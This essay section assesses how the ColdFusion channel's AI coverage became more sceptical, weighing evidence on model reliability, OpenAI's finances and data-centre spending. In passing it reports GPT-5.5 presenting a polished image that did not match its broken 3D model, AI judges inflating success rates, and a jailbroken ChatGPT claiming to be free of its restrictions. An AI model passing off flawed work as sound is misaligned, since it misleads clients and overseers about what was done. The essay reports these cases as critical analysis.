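The later coverage is better on reliability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Its graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Fable 5.2 an average of 82%, so the work was often most of the way to that standard, but an employer would still need someone who could find what was wrong with it.

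Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The Center for AI Safety saw something similar, which is why it added the critic. When it tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, the measured success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 6.25% to 17.9%. A company that graded its AI products this way could overstate their success rate nearly threefold without meaning to deceive anyone.

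The errors aren't concentrated in the hardest work, either. On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success doesn't decline as projects take people longer. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A manager therefore can't safely use a task's length to decide whether to give it to an agent.

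Altraide's medical example is weaker. He apparently cited around 100 malfunctions of AI medical devices recorded by the US Food and Drug Administration, some involving botched surgery. A report to the regulator doesn't establish that the AI caused the harm, and without knowing how many operations went well, a viewer can't tell whether the devices are more dangerous than the alternative.

### Does the spending pay?

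The February 2026 video on OpenAI is strongest on the company's finances. According to Summify, OpenAI had committed more than $1 trillion to AI infrastructure over eight years and had recurring revenue of about $13 billion. The commitment averages at least $125 billion a year, nearly ten times that revenue. Altraide cited internal forecasts of a $14 billion loss in 2026 and possible bankruptcy by 2027. He also reported that ChatGPT's market share had fallen from about 86% to 65% in a year. He took OpenAI's decision to test advertising as a sign of strain because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called ads a last resort.

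Sora later became a good example of the same problem. According to Summify's *OpenAI Kills Sora then Descends into Chaos*, the app reportedly cost up to $15 million a day to run and earned $2.1 million in its lifetime, which would cover less than three and a half hours at that rate.

But OpenAI had also raised $122 billion by then, which makes bankruptcy by 2027 look much less likely. Revenue has also grown faster than most people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. A comparison based on $13 billion was therefore soon outdated, though the growth doesn't settle whether either company can make a profit.

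The wider economic benefit is still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. The first figure is low because most of the money goes on imports. He calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The hope in the early videos that better AI would bring broad benefits may still prove right, but so far most of the measured gain comes from construction and share prices.

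The Bank of England shares some of Altraide's worry. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reports the Bank's warning that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. The warning is compatible with rapid technical progress, because a useful technology can still ruin its investors, as railways did in the 1840s.

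The data-centre video, *Why Building AI Data Centres Isn’t Working Anymore* (2026), overreaches more. According to its description on TheTVDB, half of AI data projects are "delayed or canceled". That figure combines two very different outcomes, since a delayed project may still open. Furman expects the building programme to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history.

### Why the coverage changed

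No interview has turned up in which Altraide explains the change. Judging by the episode notes, his long conversation with Akkas covered his career, social media and conspiracy theories. He comes closest to explaining it in the May 2023 description of a video about Altman, where he recalled covering OpenAI since 2017, when it was already "achieving breakthroughs", and wrote that only time would tell whether Altman became a hero or a villain. The explanation that follows is therefore inference.

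ColdFusion's AI coverage probably became more sceptical because its subject changed. In 2018 Altraide was describing a robot hand and a network that designed other networks, neither of which anyone was trying to sell to his viewers. After ChatGPT, most AI news concerned products, share prices and executives. When the channel did cover research, the old optimism tended to return, which suggests that Altraide had not simply become pessimistic about AI. In November 2023 the channel announced that Meta and other researchers had achieved a kind of mind-reading with AI, and in June 2024 it suggested that detecting cancer from a drop of blood "may just be around the corner".

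New evidence explains part of the change. Builder.ai collapsed, and some firms rehired people. These are good reasons to distrust companies, but not to think the technology has stalled. The evidence of its capability grew stronger as the coverage became more sceptical.

OutlierKit credits *OpenAI is Suddenly in Trouble* with 2.2 million views, 2.7 times the channel's recent median, and claims that sceptical AI videos do better than optimistic ones. But its AI-generated analysis gives no figures for the optimistic ones. The channel's three biggest recent successes are about Samsung, Windows 11 and the poverty of Generation Z, so viewers' interest in crises isn't limited to AI. Optimistic videos used to be popular too. The 2016 explainer had drawn 1.5 million views by March 2019, when the channel was much smaller, and OutlierKit gives the same figure for *The AI Industry is a Complete Mess*.

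Altraide seems to have chosen the titles more to attract views than to reflect his arguments. TheTVDB's description of *Replacing Humans with AI is Going Horribly Wrong* is very balanced, and the same video circulated under the milder title about companies' regrets. TheTVDB's description of *Are We Really Ready for AI Coding?* (2025) covers both enthusiasm and doubts about vibe coding, in which a person describes a program to an AI and lets it write the code. *AI Deception* promises a truth "somewhere in the middle". Someone who reads only the titles will think Altraide is far more hostile to AI than his descriptions suggest.

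The later videos may also be more sceptical because they are longer. The two 2018 videos ran for six minutes each, while the recent average is over 19 minutes according to OutlierKit, which leaves time for costs and complaints. The later scepticism also may not be Altraide's alone, since the credits for the Builder.ai video list Akkas as a producer.

### Doubting hype and fearing AI

People often use "scepticism" for two different views of AI. One is doubt about hype, the belief that AI does less than its sellers claim. The other is concern about safety, the belief that AI may do serious harm through misuse, through mistakes when it has real power, or because people lose control of it. These views can conflict, since someone who believes that AI fails at nearly every job has little reason to worry that it will outwit its makers.

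They overlap when a system is capable enough to act but not reliable enough to trust. The Center for AI Safety describes a client who wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on the model. A client who looked only at the picture would have been fooled. This is a failure of ability, and also the sort of deception that would be dangerous in a system with more responsibility.

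The ColdFusion video that comes closest to this subject is a half-hour one from March 2026 on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent act through a user's own computer and accounts. Its description, in TheTVDB's *How The Internet’s Favourite AI Employee Went Rogue* (2026), presents the episode as proof that such agents "can be the future but also a huge disaster". In raising this safety concern, the channel takes the technology's power seriously, which it doesn't do in most of its complaints about hype.

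The 2022 video had more on misuse, including a fake *New York Times* website filled with AI-written articles and a chatbot that found weaknesses in financial code. It also repeated an exchange in which ChatGPT wrote that it was alive and free after users had prompted it to drop its restrictions. The exchange is good evidence that the restrictions were weak, but almost no evidence that the program had desires of its own.

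The short descriptions and summaries available don't mention alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) or how a company should test a model before releasing it, though the videos may well say more. The video on OpenAI's troubles has the clearest material on who holds AI companies to account. It opens with the company sending people to strangers' doors to demand records of their contacts with former employees and congressional offices. This seems to refer to the subpoenas that OpenAI served in 2025 on small nonprofits, some of which were campaigning for AI regulation.
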